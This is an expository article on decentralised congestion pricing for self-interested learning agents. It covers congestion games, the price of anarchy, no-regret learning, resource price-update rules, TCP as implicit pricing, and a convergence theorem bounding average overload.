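# Congestion pricing for self-interested learning agents without a central coordinator

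## Why selfish learners overload a shared resource

Congestion pricing means charging for a shared resource according to how crowded it is. Cities do this with roads, and engineers have applied it to data networks, power grids and computing services. In the decentralised version, each resource sets a price from its own load, raising it under overload and lowering it when there is room. Users are not asked for their preferences, and no central coordinator allocates shares. The users, or agents, may be people or programs (including agents built on language models), and each chooses its own use to serve its own interest. An agent often does not know beforehand which choice is best, so it has to learn by trial while all the others are learning too.

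### Load, capacity and externality

A resource is anything that several agents use and that can carry only a limited load. Its load is the total use in one round, its capacity is the most it should carry, and its overload is the amount by which load exceeds capacity. *Pricing Mechanism for Resource Sustainability in Competitive Online Learning Multi-Agent Systems* (Tampubolon and Boche, 2019) gives two examples. In a data network, users choose paths for their data, and each choice adds load to the links and routers on that path. In a power grid, electric vehicle owners choose when to charge, and their combined charging adds load at particular hours.

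Suppose the cable under a street can carry 100 kilowatts, and twelve cars start charging at 11 kilowatts each when their owners come home. The load is 132 kilowatts, 32 more than the cable can carry, though nine cars would have fitted. Each owner weighs the convenience of a full battery against the electricity bill, but doesn't consider the risk of an outage for the rest of the street. That risk is an externality, which is harm that an agent's use causes to others and that the agent isn't charged for. On a data link, the externality is the delay that one user's traffic adds to everyone else's. It can grow out of proportion to the extra traffic, because an overloaded network may lose much of its useful throughput, which network engineers call congestion collapse.

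### The two-road example

Game theorists study such situations as congestion games, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) defines a congestion game as having n agents and m resources. Each agent picks a subset of the resources, for example the links that make up a route. The load of a resource is the number of agents that picked it. Each resource has a cost that depends only on its load and never falls as the load rises, and an agent's total cost is the sum of the costs of the resources it picked. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice.

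The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Two roads lead from the same start to the same destination, and there are so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic. The first road is wide and always takes one hour. The second is narrow and takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers uses it. The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so a selfish driver has no reason to take the wide one. In equilibrium everybody takes the narrow road, and the average trip takes one hour.

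The drivers could lower their total cost by splitting evenly between the roads. If a fraction x takes the narrow road, the total cost is x · x + (1 − x) · 1, which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then have a cost of 1/2 and half have a cost of 1, for a total of 0.75. This split does not last among selfish drivers, since anyone on the wide road can halve their own cost by switching. A driver who switches ignores the effect on those already on the narrow road. An extra driver there has a cost of x and also adds x to the combined cost of the others, so the full cost of the extra trip is 2x. At the even split, this equals 1, the cost of the wide road, so a toll equal to the cost a driver adds for the others would keep the drivers at that split.

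The price of anarchy is the total cost in equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. When a game has several equilibria with different costs, the worst one counts. Here the price of anarchy is 1/0.75, or 4/3, and no network of any shape has a higher one as long as each road's cost is a straight-line function of its load and every driver is negligibly small. Roughgarden and Tardos proved this in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001), and Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses gave a proof of a few lines in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (2004). Let each road cost q · load + r, let f be the loads in equilibrium and x the loads in any other traffic pattern, and write C for total cost.

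1. In equilibrium everyone is on a cheapest route. If the costs stayed frozen at their equilibrium level, no other pattern would be cheaper, so C(f) is at most the sum of (qf + r)x over all roads.
2. The square (x − f/2)² is never negative, so fx is at most x² + f²/4. Putting this into the sum shows that it is at most C(x) + C(f)/4.
3. Hence three quarters of C(f) is at most C(x), and C(f) is at most 4/3 of the lowest total cost.

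The 4/3 bound depends heavily on delay rising in a straight line with load. In *Routing Games*, Roughgarden (2007) replaces the narrow road's delay x with x raised to a high power p. The equilibrium delay is still 1, but moving a small fraction of drivers to the wide road would now leave the narrow road with almost no delay, so the price of anarchy grows without limit as p rises. Real links often behave more like this, with little delay until they are nearly full and a great deal afterwards. When individual agents are large enough to affect the load, the bound for straight-line delays also rises, from 4/3 to 5/2.

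Adding links does not reliably reduce delay either. In Braess's paradox, also in Roughgarden's chapter, each of two routes has one link whose delay equals the fraction of traffic using it and one link with a fixed delay of 1. Traffic splits evenly, and everyone's delay is 1.5. Adding a zero-delay shortcut that joins the two variable-delay links draws all the traffic onto both of them and raises everyone's delay to 2.

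### The potential function

Rosenthal's main result was that every congestion game has a Nash equilibrium in which each agent has settled on a choice and none can lower its own cost by moving alone. The proof uses a potential, which is the sum of c(1) + c(2) + … + c(ℓ) over all resources, where ℓ is a resource's load and c is its cost function. Each resource's sum is the total cost its agents would incur if they arrived one at a time and each incurred only the cost at the moment of arrival. An agent that switches resources removes the last term from the old resource's sum, which equals its old cost, and adds a term to the new resource's sum, which equals its new cost. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as that agent's own cost. Each selfish improvement lowers the potential, and because there are finitely many states, the improvements must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium.

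A four-driver version of the two-road example, adapted from the lecture notes of Sakos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy*, shows how the potential differs from the total cost. Each driver on the wide road has a cost of 4, and each driver on the narrow road has a cost equal to the number of drivers on it. With two drivers on each road, the potential is (1 + 2) + (4 + 4) = 11 and the total cost is 2 · 2 + 2 · 4 = 12, the lowest possible. If one driver moves from the wide road to the narrow one, that driver's cost falls from 4 to 3 and the potential falls from 11 to 10. But the total cost rises to 13, because the cost for each of the two drivers already on the narrow road rises from 2 to 3. The agents are therefore jointly minimising the potential, while the group would be better off minimising the total cost.

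Rosenthal's argument also needs the agents to move one at a time, each knowing the loads. Agents that learn do neither.

### How a learning agent chooses

A learning agent faces the same choice in every round. It picks an option, or a probability for each option, incurs a cost, receives feedback and adjusts. Dadi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. With full information, the agent sees the cost of every resource in that round; with semi-bandit feedback, it sees the cost of each resource it used; with bandit feedback, it sees only its total cost. The feedback may also be noisy, meaning correct on average but inaccurate in any single round.

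Such an agent is usually judged by its regret, which is how much better the best fixed choice would have done in hindsight than the choices the agent made. A learning rule is called "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero. An agent can meet this modest standard of rationality without knowing anything about the other agents.

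Mirror descent is the best-known family of rules that meet it. The agent keeps a score for each option. After each round, it updates the scores by adding the agent step γ times the latest gradient, which is the direction in which its payoff rises fastest. With a short list of options, this means subtracting γ times each option's latest cost from that option's score. The mirror step then turns the scores into an allowed choice, favouring high scores and penalising lopsided choices. If the penalty is based on entropy, the result is Hedge, in which the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of that option's score.

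In the two-road example, suppose a large population of drivers all run Hedge with γ = 1 and see the cost of both roads after each round. All scores start at zero, so half the drivers take each road in round 1. The wide road costs 1 and the narrow one 0.5, which makes the scores −1 and −0.5. Each driver then takes the narrow road with probability e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + e^(−1)), or about 0.62. This probability keeps rising in the next rounds.

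| Round | Score, wide road | Score, narrow road | Share on narrow road | Average cost per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.750 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.50 | 0.62 | 0.765 |
| 3 | −2 | −1.12 | 0.71 | 0.793 |
| 4 | −3 | −1.83 | 0.76 | 0.819 |

The drivers happen to start at the best possible split, and learning moves them away from it. Over the four rounds, a driver's expected total cost is about 3.13, compared with 2.59 for staying on the narrow road throughout. The regret is 0.53, and the learning rule reduces it the only way it can, by sending still more traffic to the narrow road. In the long run, the share of traffic on that road and the average cost both approach 1.

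### Where learners end up

Most theory about a single learner assumes that the learner's environment does not change. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this assumption holds when the other agents' policies are fixed and fails when those agents are learning.

Dadi and colleagues explain that the absence of regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed choice. Every Nash equilibrium is such a pattern, but so are others, including some in which agents keep using options that are worse for them whatever the rest do. The 5/2 limit on the price of anarchy also applies to these patterns, so average cost stays bounded even if play never settles.

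Reaching a Nash equilibrium requires further conditions on the learning rule or the game. Sakos notes that in games with very many small agents, no-regret learning approaches equilibrium on average over the rounds. With fewer, larger agents, the potential function helps. Barakat (2025), in *Online Learning in Potential Games*, shows that if all agents follow their gradients with full information and small enough steps, the potential improves in every round, and at least one of the first O(1/ε²) rounds comes within ε of equilibrium. Dadi and colleagues proved convergence with bandit feedback alone, for a rule that also keeps regret low. Their bound on the number of rounds grows with the 13.5th power of the number of agents, so it gives little indication of how long convergence takes in practice.

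Neither result shows whether the choices in the latest round are good. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) settles this for games in which all agents have the same options and every cost rises strictly with load. Under its learning rule, the most that any agent could gain by deviating shrinks with the cube root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The rule requires more than ordinary self-interest, because each agent must know how many others there are, see the load on the resources it used, and apply a correction that pulls its behaviour towards the population's average.

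Without such conditions, play may not converge. Michou and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Palaiopanos and colleagues that exponential weights, the rule behind Hedge, can cycle or become chaotic even in a two-player congestion game. Agents that react at the same time to the same costs can all overshoot, even when the game has a potential function.

### Staying within capacity and minimising total cost

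Even if the learners reach an equilibrium, the load may exceed the resource's capacity. If the narrow road has a capacity of 0.6, all the drivers still end up on it, overloading it by 0.4, and none of them gains by leaving. The capacity isn't part of the loss each driver tries to minimize, so it doesn't affect what the driver learns. Tampubolon and Boche make the general point that the equilibria mirror descent moves towards may exceed the resource limits, so there is no reason to expect agents who simply follow it to use resources sustainably.

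The cost function usually does not reflect the resource's capacity limit. Roughgarden's model sets no explicit capacities, and Correa and colleagues report that traffic modellers criticise the common delay formulas for giving a finite travel time for any volume of traffic, as though a road could carry arbitrarily many cars. Other formulas make delay approach infinity near capacity, but in tests they produced unrealistically long travel times and roundabout routes. Queues physically limit the use of some resources. In the model of Courcoubetis and Dimakis (2025), in *Selfish Behavior and Resource Competition in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents queue for things such as charging stations, and waiting times hold use down to the rate of supply, as a price would, but the time lost benefits no one.

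A designer can therefore have two different goals, keeping load within capacity and minimising total cost, and meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. In the two-road example, if the narrow road has a capacity of 0.9, a load of 0.9 is within capacity but gives a total cost of 0.91, when the minimum is 0.75. If the capacity is 0.4, minimising total cost puts a load of 0.5 on the narrow road and overloads it.

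The gap can be very large. Correa and colleagues take the Braess network with its shortcut, limit each of the two load-dependent links to half the traffic, and add a bypass with a high fixed cost M. Half the drivers use the shortcut and fill both limited links, which leaves the other half only the bypass, at cost M. This is an equilibrium because nobody can switch to a cheaper route that still has space, yet the total cost is (M + 1)/2, while a different arrangement within the same limits would cost 1.5. With M = 29, the equilibrium costs ten times as much. The same network also has a better equilibrium. Correa and colleagues proved that with straight-line costs, the best equilibrium within capacity always costs at most 4/3 of the optimum, but selfish agents may not find it.

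In a follow-up paper, *Coordinated Online Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Coupled Constraints* (2020), Tampubolon and Boche observe that most methods that aim to improve the whole population's welfare as well as relieve overload need either a high degree of control over the agents or specific information about them, such as their utilities. Their own pricing method uses only the congestion of the resources. The tradeoff is that they can guarantee only relief from overload, although the agents' overall welfare also improved in their simulations.

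## How a resource can set its own price

Internet traffic researchers derived a price rule of much the same form long before Tampubolon and Boche. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, posed the problem that such a price solves. Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, derived a rule by which each network link adjusts a price based on its own load. Under stricter assumptions about the agents, this rule also leads them to the allocation with the highest total utility.

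### Splitting the problem with a price

Suppose n agents share one resource with capacity K. Agent 1 uses an amount x₁ and gets utility U₁(x₁) from it, agent 2 uses x₂, and so on. The problem is to

maximise U₁(x₁) + … + Uₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ K.

A central planner would have to know every user's utility function to solve this directly. In a network, the planner might also have to coordinate all users at once, because users who share no link still affect each other through other users.

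Low and Lapsley avoid both requirements by replacing the capacity limit with a charge. The Lagrangian is total utility minus a price p, which is at least zero, times the difference between load and capacity:

L = U₁(x₁) + … + Uₙ(xₙ) − p · (x₁ + … + xₙ − K)

The same terms in a different order are

L = [U₁(x₁) − p · x₁] + … + [Uₙ(xₙ) − p · xₙ] + p · K

Each bracket now contains only one agent's use, so at a given price L is highest when each agent separately maximises its own utility minus price times use. A self-interested agent would do this anyway. The remaining problem is to find the right price.

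1. Let D(p) be the highest value of L at price p. It is never below the best total utility possible within capacity, because for any allocation within capacity the charge in the first formula is zero or negative.
2. If the utilities are concave, meaning that each further unit is worth no more than the one before, then at some price D(p) equals that best total (given a mild technical condition). The right price is the one that minimises D.
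3. The slope of D is capacity minus load. A small rise in p adds K times the rise to the last term of L and subtracts the load times the rise from the brackets. The agents also change their use a little, but this has almost no effect on D because each was already at its own best choice.
4. To go downhill, the price must rise when load exceeds capacity and fall when there is room.

This gives the capacity price:

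new price = max(0, old price + ζ × (load − capacity))

The price step ζ sets how far the price moves in one round, and taking the maximum with zero prevents the resource from paying agents to use it. The rule needs only the resource's load and capacity, not information about utilities. Economists call this kind of adjustment tâtonnement, French for "groping". They have studied it in Fisher markets, where buyers with fixed budgets compete for goods in fixed supply. *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (2024) reports that tâtonnement in these markets also amounts to a downhill search on a convex function of the prices.

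### A link with two users

Two users share a link with capacity 10. With a share x of the link, the first user has utility 6 ln x and the second has 14 ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. At price p, the first user maximises 6 ln x − p · x. The slope of this expression is 6/x − p, which is zero at x = 6/p, so the first user chooses 6/p. The second user likewise chooses 14/p, so the load is 20/p. The load equals the capacity when p = 2, and the users' shares are then 3 and 7.

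If the price starts at 1 and ζ is 0.05, it approaches 2 from below.

| Round | Price | First user | Second user | Load | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 | 20.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 9.33 | 13.33 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 3.60 | 8.40 | 12.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.77 | 3.40 | 7.92 | 11.32 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 3.27 | 7.64 | 10.91 | 0.91 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

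Meanwhile D falls from 37.70 at price 1 to 34.59 at price 1.5 and 33.83 at price 2. The last figure equals the users' total utility at shares of 3 and 7, as the derivation requires. An equal split would give them a total of 32.19.

The link is overloaded in every round of the table, so the price does not enforce the limit while it is still adjusting. Each round raises the price by 0.05 times that round's overload, so a total rise of 1 takes 1/0.05 = 20 units of overload, which a real link would have to queue or drop. *Dynamic Pricing for Non-fungible Resources* (Diamandis, Evans and colleagues, 2022) deals with such excesses on blockchains by separating the target towards which the price steers usage from a higher hard limit that no single round may exceed.

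The first user spends 6 in every round (price times use) and the second spends 14. In the scheme of Kelly and colleagues, each user names the amount it is willing to pay and the network divides its capacity in proportion, so the first user gets 6/20 of this link and the second gets 14/20. Low and Lapsley note that Kelly's users choose their payments and receive what the network allocates, while users in their own scheme choose their rates and pay what the network charges. Both schemes arrive at 3 and 7 here. Kelly and colleagues call such a division proportionally fair. In the basic version, where all users count equally, this means that switching to any other feasible division would change the users' shares by percentages that add up to zero or less.

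### The shadow price

The clearing price of 2 also measures the value of extra capacity. With capacity K, the best total utility on the two-user link is 6 ln(0.3K) + 14 ln(0.7K). Its slope is 20/K, which is 2 at a capacity of 10. This slope is the shadow price, the gain per unit from a small increase in capacity. A whole extra unit would raise total utility by 1.91, because the value of extra capacity falls as capacity grows. If the link's owner could add capacity for less than 2 per unit, a small expansion would raise the users' total utility by more than it cost.

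At the clearing price, both users also value their last unit at 2 (6/3 for the first and 14/7 for the second), so shifting a little capacity from one to the other would not raise their total value. Users who face the same price equalize their marginal values whatever that price is, and adjusting the price then makes their total demand match capacity.

If capacity is not scarce, the shadow price is zero. If neither user could send more than 4, their combined load would never exceed 8, so an extra unit of capacity would be useless. The update would lower the price to zero and keep it there. The capacity price therefore does not reduce delay when load is below the limit. If the narrow road in the two-road example had a capacity of 1, its capacity price would stay at zero while every driver crowded onto it.

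Diamandis and colleagues replace the hard limit with a loss function that specifies how unhappy the designer is with each level of load. The best price then equals the marginal loss, which is the extra loss from one more unit of load. The capacity price is the special case in which the loss is zero up to capacity and infinite beyond it.

### How large a step is safe

If the price is 2 + e, where e is a small error relative to the clearing price of 2, the load is 20/(2 + e), or approximately 10 − 5e. An update with step ζ therefore changes the error from e to approximately (1 − 5ζ)e. The error shrinks only if 1 − 5ζ is between −1 and 1, so the update is locally stable for ζ between 0 and 0.4.

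At ζ = 0.05, each round removes about a quarter of the remaining error. At 0.2, a single round removes nearly all of it. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the price overshoots every round, but by less each time, while above 0.4 the overshoots grow. With ζ = 0.5, for example, a price of 2.1 is followed by 1.86, 2.23 and 1.71.

The 5 in this calculation is how fast demand falls as the price rises, and it depends on the users. With a hundred times as many users and a hundred times the capacity, the clearing price would still be 2, but demand would fall a hundred times as fast, so the safe limit would drop from 0.4 to 0.004.

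Low and Lapsley proved a guarantee for whole networks that holds from any starting price. The step must be smaller than 2 divided by the product of three numbers: the number of links on the longest path, the number of users on the most shared link, and the most that any user changes its rate per unit of price. For the two-user link, if neither user can send more than 10, the limit is 0.06. This is much stricter than 0.4 because it assumes the strongest possible response at every price, and these users respond far more sharply at low prices than at prices near 2.

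They also tested the rule on a prototype with two personal computers. Three data sources started 40 seconds apart, and the links updated their prices every half second, aiming for 200 packets per interval. The total stayed near 200 as sources came and went, and rates and prices were close to the calculated optimum. When one source had twice the utility of the others, it received about twice the bandwidth. This was a small network in which conditions changed slowly. If demand differs in every round, no single price can balance supply and demand in all of them. *Multidimensional Blockchain Fees are (Essentially) Optimal* (2024) therefore aims for prices that balance total supply and demand over many rounds, and applies the same kind of small correction after each round.

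### Changing the price by a percentage

Diamandis and colleagues set the additive update beside a multiplicative one:

new price = old price × exp(ζ × (load − capacity))

Here a given overload raises the price by the same percentage whatever the current price is. A positive price stays positive, so the formula doesn't need to take a maximum with zero, but a price that starts at zero stays at zero. Ethereum developers have proposed this form for a blockchain with several priced resources, and Ethereum's existing base fee also adjusts to move the load towards a target.

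On the two-user link, again with ζ = 0.05, the price is now 1, 1.65, 1.83, 1.92, 1.96. It approaches the clearing price faster because, near a price p, a multiplicative step of ζ has about the same effect as an additive step of ζ × p. For the same reason, the safe range near the clearing price is half as wide, and ζ must stay below 0.2. Diamandis and colleagues warn that with many resources the multiplicative form can have vanishing gradients, which make the corrections too small to be useful.

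### Several resources

In a network, the Lagrangian has one price for each resource, and each resource updates its own price. An agent pays the sum of the prices of everything it uses. Suppose two links in a row each have capacity 10. One user sends over both links, each link has one other user, and all three users have utility ln x, where x is their sending rate. Both prices settle at 0.15, so the single-link users pay 0.15 per unit and send 6.67 each, while the two-link user pays 0.30 per unit and sends 3.33. Low and Lapsley acknowledge that their scheme discriminates against long connections, but they consider this natural because such connections use more capacity for each unit delivered. They note that weighting the utilities can correct it.

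Separate prices matter because one resource can be scarce while another has spare capacity. Diamandis and colleagues describe a blockchain that charges for computation and bandwidth in a single unit. A surge in demand for computation raises the price of that unit, which drives away transactions that need only bandwidth, even though bandwidth is plentiful.

### TCP as an implicit price

The Internet used something like a capacity price before anyone had worked out the theory. In October 1986, throughput between two sites in Berkeley, California, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson and colleagues responded with new rules for TCP, the protocol that governs most internet transfers. A sender slowly increases the amount of data it has in transit while packets arrive safely, and halves it when a packet goes missing. Links drop packets when their buffers overflow,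 so the chance of a loss rises with load, much as a price would.

*Control of communication networks* (Key and Massoulié, 2008) shows how to read TCP's congestion control as maximising a utility. Models of TCP Reno, a classic version of the protocol, put the sending rate x at 1/(T√p) in suitable units, where T is the round-trip time and p is the probability of losing a packet. At the same loss probability, a sender with twice the round-trip time therefore gets half the rate. Suppose a sender treats p as a price and has the utility −1/(T²x). Its marginal utility is 1/(T²x²), and setting this equal to p gives Reno's rate, x = 1/(T√p). Reno senders thus behave as if they were maximising this utility minus px, the rate at which they lose packets. The utility is inferred from the software's behaviour and may have little to do with what the people sending the data want.

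The match is even closer when senders respond to queues. A queue grows by the amount that arrivals exceed capacity, shrinks when there is room, and never falls below zero, so its length follows the capacity price update without any computation. TCP Vegas, another version of the protocol, responds to queueing delay, which is queue length divided by link capacity, so its price step is in effect 1/capacity. Vegas senders act as if their utilities were logarithmic, like those of the two users above.

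Kelly and colleagues generalised TCP's pattern of gradual increases and proportional cuts. In one of their two classes of algorithm, a sender raises its rate by an amount that depends on its willingness to pay, and lowers it in proportion to its current rate times the price. The link's price depends only on the current load, so only the sender adjusts gradually. In the other class, the link adjusts its price gradually, as in Low and Lapsley's rule. Kelly and colleagues proved that both classes converge, using a quantity that improves continuously as the algorithm runs, much as Rosenthal's potential falls with each selfish move.

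TCP senders don't pay money for lost packets. In Low and Lapsley's scheme, the price can be part of a user's bill or just a control signal that the software follows. A signal is enough for agents built to cooperate. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which robots and language-model agents on a rescue team send a message only if its value to the team exceeds the price of the radio capacity it needs. A self-interested agent has no such reason to respect a price it never has to pay.

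### What the derivation assumes

Without concave utilities, a market-clearing price may not exist. Suppose two users share a link with capacity 10. Each needs exactly 6 units, which it values at 12 in total, and has no use for fewer. At any price below 2 per unit, both want their 6 units and the load is 12. Above 2, neither wants any and the load is zero. At exactly 2, both are indifferent, so something other than the price must break the tie to reach the best outcome, in which only one user is served.

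Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) meet the same difficulty in *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances*, which assigns requests to copies of a language model compressed to different degrees. Each copy has a capacity price, and each request goes to the copy with the best score after subtracting that price and a second price for lost quality. This assignment is optimal only if the prices are already optimal and ties are broken correctly. Diamandis and colleagues also face all-or-nothing choices, because a blockchain either includes a transaction or leaves it out. Their optimum holds only on average over many blocks.

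Splitting the Lagrangian also requires each agent's utility to depend only on its own use. In a congestion game, an agent's cost depends on everyone's load, so the brackets no longer separate. The price update can still push load towards capacity, but the derivation no longer shows that it maximises total utility. *Resource-Aware Control via Dynamic Pricing for Congestion Game with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Tampubolon, Ceribasic and Boche, 2020) applies a similar update to a congestion game and does not guarantee a social optimum.

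The agents must also be price-taking, meaning that they treat the price as given. This is doubtful for a user with 7 of a link's 10 units, who could lower the price by using less. However, *Network Optimization and Control* calls the framework "remarkably robust" to such gaming. Simple learners can meet the condition, such as an agent that runs Hedge on the prices it has faced and ignores its own effect on them.

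Learning agents do violate the assumption of immediate best responses. In the table, the first user cuts its use from 6 to 4 as soon as the price rises from 1 to 1.5. A learner cannot do that. The agents of Tampubolon and colleagues add the price to a noisy cost and shift their scores a little each round, so their use depends on the whole history of prices. The load that a resource observes then differs from the load in the slope of D, and Low and Lapsley's proof does not apply. Their second theorem covers users who respond late or to outdated prices, but it still assumes that these users calculate an exact best response to the prices they have. Karbowski (2002), in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"*, found the proof of that theorem incomplete and proposed a repair.

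*Bring Your Own Objective* (2026) describes a design for data centres in which learning agents bid for bandwidth at auction. The paper warns that agents may chase prices or cause oscillations if they adapt too aggressively or all at once. The design limits how often agents can update and smooths the prices they learn from, but it does not guarantee convergence for arbitrary learning rules.

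## Pricing agents that are still learning

When agents run mirror descent on noisy feedback, the mechanism that Tampubolon and Boche proposed in 2019 is guaranteed to shrink the average overload towards zero, at a rate derived in their paper.

### One round of the mechanism

All scores and prices start at zero. Each round then has three steps.

1. Every agent turns its scores into a choice with the mirror step, and all agents act at once.
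2. Every agent observes a noisy estimate of its payoff gradient, subtracts the current price of the resources that each option uses, and adds γ times the result to its scores.
3. Each resource measures its own load, updates its price and broadcasts it for the next round.

The price update is

new price = max(0, (1 − η) × old price + ζ × (load − capacity))

and agents weigh this price by the factor β. Apart from the leak η, it is the capacity price from the previous section.

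The price must enter step 2 with a minus sign, so that it lowers the score of an overloaded resource. Equation (3) of the 2019 paper has a plus sign, which would reward agents for crowding onto the most overloaded resource. This is a misprint, since the paper's proof and the two papers that followed in 2020 all use a minus.

The leak keeps old overload from dominating the price indefinitely. Without it, a price that has climbed during a long overload can outweigh everything else the agents care about. A leak of 1 erases the old price, so the new one reflects only the latest round. Multiplying every price by the factor β has the same effect on agents as using a price step of β × ζ, so doubling β is equivalent to doubling ζ.

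Suppose the narrow road in the two-road example has a capacity of 0.6. The wide road always costs 1, and the narrow one now costs x plus its price. Drivers are indifferent when 60% of them take the narrow road and its price is 0.4. The table shows a large population of Hedge drivers with γ, ζ and β all equal to 1 and no leak. These steps are too large for the theorem below, but they keep the example short.

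| Round | Price | Share on narrow road | Load minus capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.46 | −0.14 |
| 11 | 0.61 | 0.41 | −0.19 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
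| 13 | 0.23 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 14 | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.07 |

The load passes 0.6 in round 2, but the price is still near zero and drivers keep moving to the narrow road until round 5. The price keeps rising while the road is overloaded, and reaches twice its equilibrium value before it starts to fall.

### The price as a running total

The overloads in rounds 2 to 8 add up to 0.80, which is also the price in round 9. With ζ = 1 and no leak, the price simply adds up the overload. The general version takes two steps. Taking the maximum with zero can only raise the price, so in every round

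ζ × (load − capacity) ≤ new price − old price + η × old price.

When these inequalities are added up over all rounds, each round's new price cancels against the next round's old price. This leaves

cumulative overload ≤ (final price + η × sum of earlier prices) / ζ.

Tampubolon and colleagues prove this as a lemma in their 2020 paper on congestion games. Overload cannot accumulate unless the price rises too, so to show that pricing works, it is enough to show that the agents' responses keep the price from growing without limit. If no agent responded to the price and the narrow road stayed 0.4 over capacity, a price without a leak would rise by 0.4ζ every round.

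The lemma also shows that the leak keeps the load above capacity. Once price and load have settled, the resource still loses a share η of its price every round, and only further overload can replace it. The excess load is therefore η × price / ζ. In the two-road example with γ = ζ = 0.1, β = 2 and η = 0.05, the narrow road carries 0.68 instead of 0.6, and drivers there face a charge of 0.32 instead of 0.4. To bring the load closer to capacity, the leak must be small compared with the price step.

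### The 2019 theorem

The theorem of Tampubolon and Boche sets β = 2 and ζ = γ, so each resource has to match its price step to the speed at which the agents learn. It also requires the leak to satisfy

η² − η/4 + γ²C²/(4K) ≤ 0.

Here C measures how strongly prices affect the agents' gradients, and K measures how strongly the mirror step penalises lopsided choices. In the two-road example with Hedge drivers, both are 1. The inequality rules out any leak of 1/4 or more. For small γ, it allows any leak from about γ²C²/K up to nearly 1/4. The printed formula appears to be missing a factor, because with β = 2 the last step of the proof needs the third term to be four times as large. Correcting this halves the largest permissible γ but does not change the rate.

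There must also be a strictly feasible point, meaning a combination of choices that keeps the load on every resource below its capacity. If the wide road had a capacity of 0.3 and the narrow one 0.6, no split of the traffic would fit, and at least one price would keep rising unless the leak held it down. When Tampubolon and colleagues set very tight capacities in a simulation, some prices rose in a straight line. They suggest treating such a rise as a sign that the limits should be loosened.

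The proof also relies on the game being monotone, a condition the theorem does not list. In a monotone game, if all agents change their choices at once, their marginal payoffs do not, on balance, rise in the direction of the change. Concavity of each agent's payoff in its own choice does not guarantee this, although the follow-up paper by Tampubolon and Boche treats it as if it did. Two agents with concave payoffs can still break the condition if each one's gain from using an option rises strongly with the other's use of it. The condition holds in the congestion game of Tampubolon and colleagues because costs there never fall as load rises, which makes Rosenthal's potential convex.

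If all this holds and the agents play T rounds, with γ proportional to 1/√T and η proportional to 1/T, then the expected average overload is at most of order 1/√T. Each resource's cumulative overload is the sum of its load minus capacity over all rounds, or zero if that sum is negative. The average overload is the Euclidean norm of these cumulative overloads, divided by T. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The expected cumulative overload may keep growing, but no faster than order √T. Noise in the agents' feedback makes the bound larger without changing its order.

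These settings require knowing T in advance. If T is unknown, the steps can shrink as 1/√t and the leak as 1/t, where t is the current round. The bound then applies to the agents' average choice so far, and it shrinks slightly more slowly, as ln^(3/2)(t)/√t.

The constants matter in practice. Tampubolon and colleagues give an explicit bound of the same order for their congestion game. In the two-road example, with the step sizes that make the bound smallest, the bound on average overload is roughly 9/√T after T rounds. Without a price, the average overload would be at most 0.4, so the bound guarantees no improvement until about round 500. Guaranteeing an average overload of 0.04 takes about 50,000 rounds, which is a few minutes for a data link that updates its price every few milliseconds but more than a century for commuters who choose a road once a day.

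### Why the price cannot run away

The proof tracks what Tampubolon and Boche call an energy function. It serves the same purpose as Rosenthal's potential, but it may rise slightly in some rounds. It has three parts. The first measures how far the agents' scores are from producing their equilibrium choices. The second is half the squared distance between the current prices and the equilibrium prices. The third is half the squared distance between the current prices and a set of reference prices, which the proof does not specify until the end.

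1. Because the game is monotone, the agents' own payoff gradients and the equilibrium prices together never push them away from equilibrium on average. This part of the change lowers the energy or leaves it alone.
2. If agents overuse a resource relative to equilibrium, its price pushes them back. This lowers the first part of the energy by γβ times the price times the overuse. The same overuse raises the price, and each of the two price distances can then grow by up to γ times the same product. With β = 2, these effects cancel.
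3. Because the steps have a finite size, each round also adds errors of order γ². One of them grows with the square of the price and could feed on itself. The leak subtracts a term that also grows with the square of the price, and the inequality between η and γ makes that term large enough to cover the error.
4. The noise is zero on average, so it too leaves only errors of order γ². With γ proportional to 1/√T, all the remaining errors over T rounds add up to no more than a constant.

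The energy therefore stays bounded in expectation. Choosing the reference prices in the proof in proportion to the cumulative overload on each resource turns this bound into a bound on the overload.

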